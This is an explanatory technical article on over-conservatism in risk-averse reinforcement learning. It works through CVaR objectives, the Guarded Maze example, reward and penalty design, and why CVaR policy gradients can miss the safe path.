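# Over-conservatism in risk-averse reinforcement learning

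## Tail-risk objectives and three ways an agent can be too cautious

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Usually the agent learns to do well on average. Risk-averse reinforcement learning instead trains it to do well in its worst attempts, and engineers consider it for tasks such as driving, robotic surgery and finance, where a rare failure can do far more harm than a slow success. A known side effect is that the agent may stop doing its task, or may do it in a needlessly roundabout way. Over-conservatism is caution that reduces task performance without a matching gain in safety, or that defeats the purpose of the task.

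### Episodes, returns and the trouble with averages

The learning program is the agent. At each step it observes a state, such as its position in a maze, and takes an action, such as a move to the left. The environment then passes to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number and may be negative. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. One run of the task is an episode, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or when time runs out. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards,

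$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum.

The same policy's return varies by chance from one episode to the next. Risk-neutral training maximises the mean return, which can hide the failures that matter most. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority. A doctor may prefer a milder treatment that works slightly less well for the majority but avoids the harm. Similarly, knowing that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes is unlikely to reassure its passengers.

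A tail-risk objective keeps the rewards as they are and changes how the returns are averaged. A designer could instead keep maximising the mean return and attach a very large penalty to every crash. Rigter warns against relying on this because choosing rewards is already difficult, and extra penalties make it harder to tell what the algorithm is optimising.

### Conditional value at risk

The most common such objective is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It depends on a risk level $\alpha$, the fraction of worst episodes that the designer wants to look at. The $\alpha$-quantile of the return is

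$$q_\alpha(R) = \min\{x : F_R(x) \ge \alpha\},$$

where $F_R(x)$ is the probability that an episode returns $x$ or less. For returns that vary continuously, CVaR is the mean of everything at or below that quantile:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)\,].$$

CVaR equals the ordinary mean at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst possible return as $\alpha$ approaches 0. It never decreases as $\alpha$ increases, as *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) says that values of $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.05 are common in practice.

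A hypothetical delivery robot's direct route has ten equally likely returns: −20, 0, 14, 16, 18, 20, 20, 22, 24 and 26. The mean is 14. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the tail is the two worst returns, the quantile is 0, and CVaR is (−20 + 0) / 2 = −10. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the tail is the five worst returns, the quantile is 18, and CVaR is (−20 + 0 + 14 + 16 + 18) / 5 = 5.6.

These levels divide the ten episodes evenly. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the tail holds two and a half episodes, and the formula above goes wrong, because it would average three whole ones and give −2. For such discrete cases Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give the alternative

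$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \sup_\nu \left\{ \nu - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\,[(\nu - R)^+] \right\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. It counts the third episode at half weight: (−20 + 0 + 7) / 2.5 = −5.2.

The quantile alone, which finance calls the value at risk, would be a simpler objective, but it doesn't measure how bad the tail is. The robot's 0.2-quantile stays at 0 whether its worst return is −20 or −2,000. Rigter points out that with a variance penalty, the score can get worse even when every possible outcome improves, if the outcomes also spread further apart.

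Many authors count costs, which an agent should keep low, and then the bad tail lies at the upper end:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,C \mid C \ge q_{1-\alpha}(C)\,].$$

If the cost is the return with its sign reversed, the direct route has a CVaR of 10 at $\alpha = 0.2$ instead of −10. The meaning of $\alpha$ can change too. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the CVaR of costs as the mean of the worst $\alpha$ fraction, but then gives a weighting formula that averages the worst $1-\alpha$. A risk level of 0.9 under one convention is therefore 0.1 under the other.

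CVaR has two forms in tasks with many steps. Static risk applies the measure once, to the return of the whole episode, as in the calculation above. Dynamic (or iterated) risk applies it at every step to the value of what follows, so caution can compound.

### What lies above the tail

Changes in the better episodes' returns don't affect CVaR as long as those episodes stay out of the tail. If the robot's eight better returns all dropped to 0, its mean would fall from 14 to −2, but its CVaR at 0.2 would still be −10. An agent that maximises only CVaR would therefore incur no penalty for the drop.

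*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) showed that several policies can share the best attainable CVaR and measured how much their mean costs can differ. In one task, an agent buys stock over ten stages without knowing the demand. Two planning methods, both set to $\alpha = 0.02$, had mean costs of 386.5 and 386.9 in the worst 2% of runs, a difference that sampling error could explain. Over all 20,000 runs, their mean costs were 286.2 and 250.4. Since the break-even cost is 400, the more cautious planner earned an average of about 114 per run and the other about 150.

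The gap arises in runs that have gone well enough that they can no longer end up in the tail. The cautious planner still prepares for the worst that could happen next, which Rigter and colleagues call "unnecessarily conservative". Their planner picks the policy with the best mean among those with the best CVaR. This removes caution that does not improve CVaR, but it cannot help where the best CVaR requires the agent to give up the task.

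### Staying away, going the long way round, and leaving

The most obvious symptom of over-conservatism is an agent that stays away from the goal, either waiting where it started or keeping to a safe corner until time runs out. A betting game in the same study produces similar behavior. The player starts with 5 units of money and may stake up to 5 in each of ten rounds. A round pays out the stake with probability 0.7 and ten times the stake with probability 0.05, and it loses the stake with probability 0.25. These odds strongly favor the player, yet at $\alpha = 0.02$ the optimal policy is never to bet, so the player ends every game with 5 units. The policy with the best mean ends with about 42 on average, but with nothing in the worst 2% of games. Whether refusing to bet is too cautious depends on what the player wanted from the game, which can't be determined from the CVaR figures alone.

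An agent may also reach the goal by a longer route than safety requires. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) plots the paths of a point-like agent that must get past an obstacle whose size varies within a known range. One of the methods, Set-EPOpt, trains for bad cases within that range, and its paths always follow the outline of the largest possible obstacle, even in a task where the real one is smaller. The paper's own method, SIRSA, takes a shorter path closer to the obstacle, but in one of the three plotted tasks the agent touched the obstacle before it corrected its course.

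The third symptom is that the agent leaves the task area. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a hazard in the middle, and the simulated world continues beyond the room. If the reward function doesn't penalize being outside, the agent can avoid the hazard by driving out the door. Its return may be about the same as if it had waited at the start, but its plotted path looks very different, and a wall in the simulation would be enough to keep it from leaving.

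A policy that looks cautious does not always protect against the bad outcomes that a risk-averse designer cares about. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) compares policies for an underwater robot that visits collection points and transmits what it has gathered. The risk-averse policy avoids carrying a large payload over long distances and transmits at the nearest available point. In scenarios with crashes, it has fewer very bad outcomes than the risk-neutral policy. A third policy, based on a rule of thumb, is also conservative, but in the scenario without crashes it has the heaviest tail of bad outcomes of all the policies.

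### Why a long route proves nothing by itself

Suppose the delivery robot can also take a detour that always returns 5, while waiting at the depot always returns −5. The three policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | Mean return | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 14 | 5.6 | −10 |
| Detour | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting | −5 | −5 | −5 |

A designer who cares about the worst 20% of episodes should prefer the detour, even though it lowers average return by 9 points. At a risk level of 0.5, the direct route is slightly better, so the detour is a mistake. An observer who sees only the agent's path cannot tell whether the detour is a mistake.

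Published mazes show the same pattern. In an example from *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024), the shortest path to the goal crosses a risky cell and has the best mean, while a longer path around the cell has a slightly lower mean but the best CVaR when $\alpha$ is small. *ACReL* (2021) uses a grid with lava, where the optimal path moves gradually further from the lava as $\alpha$ decreases. The paper describes some of its learned policies as "slightly overcautious", a judgement that is possible only because the optimal path for each risk level is known.

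### Specification failure and learning failure

When an agent really is too cautious, the cause can be a specification failure or a learning failure. In a specification failure, the cautious behaviour is best under the stated rewards and risk objective, but it is not what the designer wanted. In a learning failure, a policy with a better value under the stated objective exists, but training does not find it. A better algorithm cannot fix a specification failure, and may only make the agent learn the unwanted behaviour sooner. Changing the rewards can be wasted effort if the old ones already favoured the right policy.

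The distinction also applies outside risk-averse training. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimisation in general-purpose AI, distinguishes failing to optimise a stated objective from stating an objective that departs from the developer's intention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a specification as defective if any policy that maximises it is unacceptable, and lists indifference between importantly different outcomes among the causes. On that definition, CVaR's indifference to the better episodes can cause specification failure even when some optimal policies are good.

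One can tell which failure has occurred by comparing the CVaR of the learned policy with that of the best known alternative. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide to machine-learning projects, calls the general form of this comparison the Optimization Verification test. It starts from an output that people judge better than the system's own. If the scoring function scores that output higher, Ng attributes the error to the search algorithm, and otherwise to the scoring function. Here CVaR is the scoring function, and training is the search.

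Suppose the delivery robot, trained at $\alpha = 0.2$, waits at the depot, which gives a CVaR of −5. The same behaviour can result from a learning failure or a specification failure. If the detour is open, training has missed a policy with a CVaR of 5, which is a learning failure. If a locked gate blocks the detour, the robot can deliver only by the direct route, with a CVaR of −10, so waiting is the better choice under the stated objective. This is a specification failure if the designer wanted parcels delivered, and the designer then has to change the rewards, the risk level or the building.

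A single alternative policy with a clearly higher CVaR proves a learning failure. Greenberg and colleagues had one for the Guarded Maze, a small navigation task in which their algorithm found a safe path to the goal that the standard algorithm missed. Finding no such alternative is much weaker evidence that learning succeeded, since a better policy may exist that nobody has tried. Only an exact solution of the task or a bound on the attainable CVaR can rule that out.

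The comparison also has to hold everything else fixed: the rewards, the discount factor, the time limit, the risk level, and the choice between static and dynamic risk. It needs many episodes too, because the estimate uses only the tail. At $\alpha = 0.02$, a hundred test runs leave two in the tail, and even the 20,000 runs in the stock-buying task leave 400.

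## When waiting or leaving scores better than reaching the goal

The Guarded Maze, where the standard algorithm missed a safe path to the goal, is small enough to score each behaviour by hand. At the risk level in the original experiment, never reaching the goal scores better than taking the shortest path. If the maze also had a penalty-free exit, leaving could score better than either path to the goal.

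### Layout and rewards

Greenberg and colleagues built the maze on an 8-by-8-unit square. The agent starts each episode at a random point in the lower-left quarter, and the target is a small, fixed square. At each step the agent observes its position and moves one unit left, right, up or down, with some random noise. A move that would end in a wall leaves the agent where it was. An episode ends when the agent reaches the target or after 160 steps.

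Reaching the target earns 16 points. The agent loses one point per step until its step penalties total 32, and later steps carry no penalty. The short path to the target crosses a guarded zone. In 20% of episodes a guard is present and imposes a penalty drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. Most of these penalties are below 32, but a few are several times larger. The agent cannot tell in advance whether the guard is there. The long path avoids the zone. The return is the undiscounted sum of these rewards, and the risk level is $\alpha = 0.05$.

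### The value of each route

The following hand calculation is not from the paper. It ignores the noise and assumes that the short path takes 8 steps and the long path 24.

On the short path, the agent earns 16 − 8 = 8 points before any penalty. The average penalty is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4, so the mean return is 1.6. The long path always returns 16 − 24 = −8. An agent that never reaches the goal and never enters the guarded zone always gets −32, whether it wanders or pushes against a wall until time runs out.

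For $\alpha$ up to 0.2, the worst episodes on the short path are those with the largest charges. The charge exceeds an amount $c$ with probability $0.2\,e^{-c/32}$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives the threshold at which the tail begins, $c = 32\ln(0.2/\alpha)$. Exponential charges above any threshold exceed it by 32 on average, so the mean charge within the tail is 32 more than the threshold. The tail value of the short path is therefore

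$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = 8 - 32\left(1 + \ln\frac{0.2}{\alpha}\right), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 0.2 .$$

For larger $\alpha$ the tail contains every charge and some episodes without one, and the value is $8 - 6.4/\alpha$.

| Policy | Mean return | CVaR at 0.2 | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 1.6 | −24 | −68.4 |
| Long path | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Never arriving | −32 | −32 | −32 |

The short path is best for $\alpha$ above 0.4, and the long path is best below that. Never arriving scores better than the short path when $\alpha$ is below $0.2\,e^{-0.25} \approx 0.156$, the solution of $1 + \ln(0.2/\alpha) = 40/32$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, an agent that knew only the short path and the option of never arriving would be right to stay away from the target.

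Waiting should never score better than reaching the goal while the long path is open. The step penalties stop at 32, so even an agent that wanders for a hundred steps before arriving by that path gets 16 − 32 = −16, compared with −32 for waiting. Waiting in the intact maze is therefore a learning failure, but it would be a specification failure if the long path were blocked.

The three behaviours ranked in the same order in Greenberg and colleagues' tests. Their risk-neutral agent, which took the short path, had a mean return of 4 and a CVaR of −63. The agent trained with the standard CVaR method scored −32 on both measures. The agent that learned the long path had a mean of 2 and a CVaR of −7. These means suggest that the routes take about 6 and 14 steps, fewer than assumed in the calculation. Taking the long path therefore lowers the mean return by only about 2 points and raises the CVaR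 by 56.

### What the cap on step costs does

The return of −32 for never arriving is a product of the cap. Without it, an agent that waits for a whole episode of $T$ steps gets $-T$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ waiting then loses to the short path once an episode lasts more than about 68 steps, and with the actual limit of 160 it loses by more than 90 points. For a general time limit, waiting beats the short path when

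$$\alpha < 0.2\,\exp\!\left(1 - \frac{T+8}{32}\right).$$

Setting $T = 32$ has the same effect as the cap, and the formula again gives 0.156, while $T = 160$ gives about 0.003. The cap therefore determines which option scores better throughout the range from 0.01 to 0.05, which is common in practice. No finite time limit removes the problem at every risk level, because an exponential penalty has no upper bound.

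In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) noticed that the cap makes never reaching the goal score better than taking the short path. They thought this made the maze too easy, because an agent that maximises CVaR was less likely to settle for the short path when doing nothing scored higher. They removed the cap to create a harder test. With their settings, the short path has a CVaR of −54, while an agent that does nothing for the full 161 steps loses 161 points. Agents trained with plain CVaR policy gradients still did not reach the goal in any run. The stated objective cannot explain this, because waiting is the worst of the three behaviours in the altered maze.

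The same authors also used a maze in which the agent moves from cell to cell and loses one point per step. It can reach the target, which is worth 10 points, by a path of 6 or 14 steps, and the limit is 100 steps. The short path crosses the guarded zone, which adds a random gain or loss drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. At their risk level of 0.2, the short path has a CVaR of about 4 − 42 = −38, against −4 for the long path and −100 for waiting. The maze in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also deducts one point per step until the agent reaches the target and has a limit of 100 steps.

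A short time limit can implicitly restore the cap on the penalty for waiting. In the *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) version, the agent loses one point per step and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. An agent that waits therefore loses at most 20 points, while one that has a single bad encounter with the guard loses 60.

### A way out that costs nothing

The original maze has no exit. Suppose we add one three steps from the start that ends the episode without a penalty, so leaving returns −3. A risk-neutral agent still heads for the target, because the short path returns 1.6 on average. A risk-averse agent compares −3 with the short path's tail value, $8 - 6.4/\alpha$. The two are equal at $\alpha \approx 0.58$, and the agent leaves if $\alpha$ is lower.

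The long path is never the best choice, because it scores −8 and leaving through the door scores −3 at every risk level. Before the door was added, the long path was best for every $\alpha$ below 0.4. Even a risk-neutral agent would leave if the short path were closed, because the target is worth 16 points and the long path takes 21 more steps than the door. Risk aversion matters here because it rules out the short path, the only route on which reaching the target scores better than leaving.

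This result depends on the assumed distances. A long path of 14 steps would return 2 and beat the door. In general, leaving beats the safe path when it saves more steps than the target is worth in points. In the tests by Greenberg and colleagues, however, the long path had a CVaR of −7, probably because some starting points are far away and noise lengthens some journeys. A door that always returned −3 would also have beaten that.

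Planning theory describes a similar choice. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) concerns tasks in which an agent can enter states from which it can no longer reach the goal. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of a task with states, actions and chance.) In one of its models, the agent incurs a fixed penalty $D$ and "gives up" wherever the expected cost of reaching the goal is $D$ or more. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) models such a limit by adding an action that ends the task from any state at a cost $J$. Capping costs is thus equivalent to letting the agent quit at a fixed cost. The cap in the Guarded Maze works in much the same way, with a fixed cost of 32, although it counts steps from the start of the episode and lets the agent continue at no further cost.

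Both papers use expected costs. An agent that considers only its worst episodes will give up at least as often, because the penalty for giving up is certain and the average over the worst episodes cannot be better than the average over all episodes.

Agents also end episodes early in work unrelated to tail risk. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examined a simulated pendulum whose episodes end when it leaves a desired region. If the rewards are negative, leaving stops the losses, and the paper plots a false optimum at which the controller deliberately drives the pendulum out of the region. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) warns of the same behaviour in simulated motors, where an agent may deliberately exceed a safety limit if the penalty is too small.

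An early exit can also result from a programming error. Many implementations of imitation learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations, wrongly assign a value of zero to the state in which an episode ends. If the learned rewards are negative everywhere else, ending the episode then scores better than continuing. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a test for this error with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so a biased algorithm does well in one and badly in the other. Running both versions helps show whether the rewards or the error caused an agent to exit early.

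### Walls, penalties and time costs

The simplest remedy is to wall off the doorway so that the agent cannot leave. With both paths open, an agent at $\alpha = 0.05$ then takes the long one. The wall does not stop the agent from waiting, however, and it waits if only the short path is open, because waiting scores −32 and the short path scores −68.4.

A penalty $p$ for using the door lowers the return from leaving to $-3-p$. With both paths open, any penalty above 5 restores the long path. If only the short path exists, the penalty has to exceed

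$$21 + 32\ln\frac{0.2}{\alpha}$$

before leaving becomes worse than crossing the guarded zone. That is about 65 at $\alpha = 0.05$, and each halving of $\alpha$ adds another 22. Even 65 is enough only if waiting is expensive as well. With the cap in place the agent begins to wait once the penalty exceeds 29, and no exit penalty, however large, will make it cross.

The motor-control paper suggests a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This equals the total discounted loss of an agent that receives −1 at every step forever, so leaving to avoid these step losses never improves the return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is 100. The rule does not account for a rare loss far larger than the loss per step. In the maze with only the short path, a penalty of 100 would be enough at $\alpha = 0.05$ but too small at $\alpha = 0.01$, where the formula above gives 117.

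*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* mentions two options for its pendulum: a termination penalty and an "alive bonus", which is a reward for each step the episode continues. The bonus suits balancing, where the task is to stay in place, but in a maze it would reward the agent for waiting. If the bonus exceeded the per-step penalty by one point, waiting for 160 steps would earn 160 points, while reaching the goal after 24 steps would earn 40.

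Removing the cap makes waiting score poorly but has no effect on an agent that can leave after three steps. A penalty for not arriving discourages both waiting and leaving, provided that it applies however the episode ends. With only the short path open at $\alpha = 0.05$, a penalty above about 36 makes crossing score better than waiting, and one above 65 makes it score better than leaving too. Adding the same amount to the reward for reaching the target would have the same effect, because the total rewards under the two schemes differ by the same constant in every episode.

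| Change to the task, at $\alpha = 0.05$ | Both paths open | Only the short path open |
|---|---|---|
| Free exit, no other change | Leaves | Leaves |
| Wall across the exit | Takes the long path | Waits |
| Exit penalty | Takes the long path if the penalty exceeds 5 | Leaves up to a penalty of 29, then waits |
| No cap on step costs, 160 steps | Leaves | Leaves |
| Wall and no cap, 160 steps | Takes the long path | Takes the short path |
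| Penalty for not arriving | Takes the long path if the penalty exceeds 5 | Takes the short path if the penalty exceeds 65 |

The table does not show which outcome is desirable. Where only the short path is open, a penalty of 66 makes an agent accept an average loss of 68 in its worst episodes. The penalty must match how bad it is to fail to reach the goal, and a larger one only ensures that the agent tries to reach it.

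An infinite penalty doesn't solve the problem either. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* notes that if no policy is certain to avoid a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost, which leaves no basis for choosing between them.

Simulated pedestrians can learn to wait even under ordinary, risk-neutral training. In *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agents' rewards depend on the energy they use, and standing still uses less energy per second than walking. If the time limit is short, standing still until the end can therefore use less energy than walking to the goal. One remedy is to make the episode more than twice as long as the trip takes at the most efficient speed, $T > 2d/v^*$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal and $v^*$ is that speed. The paper instead proposes a final penalty for agents that have not arrived.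 One version bases the penalty on the agent's past speed, with a minimum of 0.1 metres per second in the formula. Without that minimum, an agent that had hardly moved would receive a penalty large enough to destabilise training, and one that had walked away from its goal could earn a positive reward.

Designers can also combine penalties. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) penalises its driving agent by 20 to 25 for straying more than 3.5 metres sideways, by 10 for taking too long to make progress, and by 1 plus the speed in metres per second for a collision. Under these final penalties alone, the agent loses less by standing still than by leaving the lane or colliding at more than 9 metres per second. The timeout penalty discourages waiting, but a sufficiently cautious agent might still wait to avoid the larger penalties.

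### Constraints in place of fixed penalties

Choosing a penalty by hand is difficult because the right size differs from task to task. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) showed this with simulated robots that had to limit the average torque in their joints to 25% of a reference level. A penalty weight of 0.1 reduced the HalfCheetah robot's reward from about 2,990 to −0.4, so it met the limit by no longer doing its task. With the same weight, a humanoid robot exceeded the limit and earned more reward than with no penalty.

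Their method keeps the limit as a separate constraint and learns the weight. It seeks

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi\; \left[\, J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big) \right],$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ the quantity under the constraint, $d$ its limit and $\lambda$ the penalty weight. The weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare. HalfCheetah then earned about 1,547, with torque at 26.7%, slightly above the limit.

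With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to choose the size of the penalty, but the constraint can still favour the wrong behaviour. Tessler and colleagues point out that a robot can satisfy a limit on torque by applying none at all. In the Guarded Maze, a constraint against using the door would have the same weakness. If both paths were open, the learned penalty would settle at about 5 and the agent would take the long path. With only the short path open and the cap in place, the penalty would rise to 29 and the agent would satisfy the constraint by waiting. A limit on the share of episodes in which the agent fails to reach the goal would address the actual concern.

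### When the boundary itself keeps the agent away

If the agent does not fully control its movements, a strong exit penalty $p$ can also make waiting score better than heading for the target. Suppose the long path runs beside an open edge, and noise carries the agent over it in 2% of episodes, after 12 steps. At $\alpha = 0.05$, those episodes make up two fifths of the tail, and the long path has a CVaR of $-9.6 - 0.4p$. Leaving deliberately scores best if the penalty is below 11, and waiting, at −32, scores best if it is above 56. The agent takes the path to the target only if the penalty is between those values. A wall would not cause this problem, since bumping into it only uses up a step.

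Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, observed this kind of avoidance in an experiment where a cart has to drive to goals along a track while balancing a pole. An episode ends, and counts as a mistake, if the cart goes more than 2.4 metres from the centre of the track or the pole tilts too far. The goals lie within 2.16 metres of the centre.

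A safety policy first learned to keep the cart and pole out of danger, without any goals. A second policy then learned to reach the goals, and at each step a switching rule determined which policy controlled the cart. The rule used the average of the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. The safety policy took over if that policy would need too many steps to return the system to a calm state, or if the system was likely to come too close to one of its limits.

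The combined system reached about 70% of its goals, while a standard method without protection reached about 98%. A map of starting positions and goals showed that the failures were concentrated near the ends of the track, where the authors say the safety policy tends to keep the cart from reaching goals. The unprotected method's success rate indicates that the cart could physically reach most of these goals, but that method also made far more mistakes during training. The protected system made at most 27 in a training run and none in some runs, so its caution had some benefit.

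The settings in the paper suggest why performance was worse on the outermost goals. The rule measures closeness to the end of the track as $|x|/2.4 - 1$, where $x$ is the cart's position, and treats a predicted value above −0.1 as dangerous. The danger zone therefore begins 2.16 metres from the centre, exactly where the range of goals ends. The safety policy takes over if the cart is predicted to overshoot one of the last goals even slightly. In a second task, with a simulated drone, the same margin begins 2.7 metres from the centre and the goals extend to 2.6 metres. The protected system reached almost as many goals in this task as the unprotected one, though its results varied more between runs. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

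The choice of switching rule involved a tradeoff between safety and success. When Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues had the safety policy take over once the estimated number of steps needed to return to a calm state exceeded 30, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few goals. With a threshold of 70 steps, it reached more goals but made many mistakes. The best compromise was to give the safety policy control at 70 steps and end its control only when the estimate fell below 30.

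## The Guarded Maze: why training misses the safe path

When both paths are open, the long path scores best in the Guarded Maze at $\alpha = 0.05$, so an agent that waits instead of taking it has failed to learn. In 2022 Greenberg and colleagues traced this failure to the standard training method, which learns only from the worst episodes and therefore never uses those that reach the target safely. They called the problem "blindness to success", proved that under certain conditions training almost never recovers from it, and proposed a remedy. Even with this remedy available, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* still lists the problem among the reasons CVaR training is slow.

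### The CVaR policy gradient

Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network. The policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$, and moving the parameters a small step along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes that action more likely. Risk-neutral training runs a batch of episodes and weights these gradients by the return, so actions from good episodes become more likely and actions from bad ones less likely.

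Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the corresponding method for CVaR. One training step works as follows.

1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy.
2. Sort the returns from worst to best and take the one at position $\alpha N$, rounded up, as the estimated quantile $\hat q_\alpha$.
3. Discard every episode with a return above $\hat q_\alpha$.
4. Weight each remaining episode by the difference between its return and $\hat q_\alpha$.
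5. Move the parameters a small distance in the resulting direction.

As a formula, the estimated gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{R_i \le \hat q_\alpha\}\,(R_i - \hat q_\alpha) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 400 episodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, the optimiser, which is the part of the program that adjusts the parameters, uses 20 episodes and ignores 380.

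The quantile appears in the weights because the tail always has the same total probability. If $f(z;\theta)$ is the density of the return and $q$ its quantile, then $\int_{-\infty}^{q} f\,dz = \alpha$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating this gives

$$\int_{-\infty}^{q} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\,dz + f(q)\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial \theta} = 0 .$$

Differentiating the CVaR itself, $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{q} z f\,dz$, and using this equation to remove the term with $\partial q / \partial \theta$ leaves

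$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_{-\infty}^{q} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\,(z - q)\,dz .$$

When a bad episode becomes more likely, it pushes out an episode at the edge of the tail. The tail gains a return of $z$ and loses one of $q$, a net change of $z - q$. In risk-neutral training, the designer can subtract any constant from the returns without biasing the gradient, but here the constant must be the quantile $q$. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary method to the worst episodes can produce an arbitrarily large error.

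No return in the tail exceeds the quantile, so every weight in the update is negative or zero. The update can make the actions of the worst episodes less likely, but it never directly reinforces a good action. Other actions become more likely only because the probabilities must sum to 1.

Tamar and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true gradient as the batch grows and that training with it converges to a local optimum. They also used the estimate to train a Tetris controller. For the proofs, they assumed that returns vary continuously, which rules out large groups of episodes with exactly the same return. They left relaxing that assumption to future work.

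### A batch of episodes in the maze

In a hypothetical batch of 400 episodes, using the path values from the earlier hand calculation, 200 episodes take the long path and return −8. In another 120, the agent never reaches the goal and the return is −32. The other 80 take the short path, and 16 of them meet the guard. The guard's charge exceeds 40 in about 29% of encounters, or roughly 5 of the 16, and brings the return below −32.

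| Behaviour | Episodes | Among the worst 20 | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long path | 200 | 0 | None |
| Short path, no charge or one below 40 | 75 | 0 | None |
| Short path, charge above 40 | 5 | 5 | Becomes less likely |
| Never arriving | 120 | 15 | None, because the weight is 0 |

The estimated quantile is the twentieth-worst return, −32. The 15 failures in the tail have exactly this return, so they get a weight of zero. The five encounters with returns below −32 get negative weights, so the update moves the agent away from the short path. After enough updates, the agent no longer crosses the guarded zone, the 20 worst returns are all −32, and learning stops.

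The paper's accompanying slides, *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning (RL)* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022), describe the same sequence. The agent learns that staying is better than the short path, and episodes that take the long path never reach the optimiser because they are never among the worst.

The agent may still take the long path often. Greenberg and colleagues trained for 250 steps with 400 episodes each, or 100,000 episodes in all. At times up to half the episodes in a batch took the long path, but none of those were among the worst 5%. In these batches, the agent had already produced the behaviour the designer wanted, but an optimiser that used only the worst 5% would have discarded those episodes.

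If only 12 of the 400 episodes in this example failed and the rest took the long path, the tail would contain those 12 and eight successful episodes. The quantile would rise to −8, each failure would have a weight of −24, and the update would discourage wandering. At this risk level, then, the method penalises failure to reach the target only once the agent reaches it in more than 95% of episodes.

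### Tail barriers

Greenberg and colleagues use the term tail barrier for a group of equally bad episodes at the bottom of the return distribution. A policy has a $\beta$-tail barrier if

$$q_{\beta'} = q_\beta \quad \text{for every } \beta' \le \beta ,$$

which means that at least a fraction $\beta$ of its episodes share the same worst return. In the Guarded Maze they observed a barrier of 0.9 under the standard method. Nine in ten episodes reached neither the target nor the guard and so had identical low returns.

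If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gradient vanishes because no episode contributes to it. Episodes above the barrier have an indicator of 0, and episodes on the barrier have a return equal to the quantile, so their weight is 0.

The zero gradient is a property of the objective as well as of the estimate. Suppose a small change to the policy reduces the share of failures from 90% to 89%. The agent reaches the target more often, but the worst 5% of episodes still return −32, so CVaR, their average, stays at −32. CVaR is therefore flat around such a policy, and even the exact gradient is zero.

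Exact ties like these are common when rewards take only a few possible values. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* reports the same flat tail in its version of the maze at the start of training, when the agent moves at random. The tail can be flat even without a cap on step costs. In the uncapped maze of Mead and colleagues, every agent that wanders until the time limit without meeting the guard loses the same number of points. Removing the cap thus makes waiting much worse without creating a training signal that favours reaching the goal, which helps explain why plain CVaR training still never reached it there.

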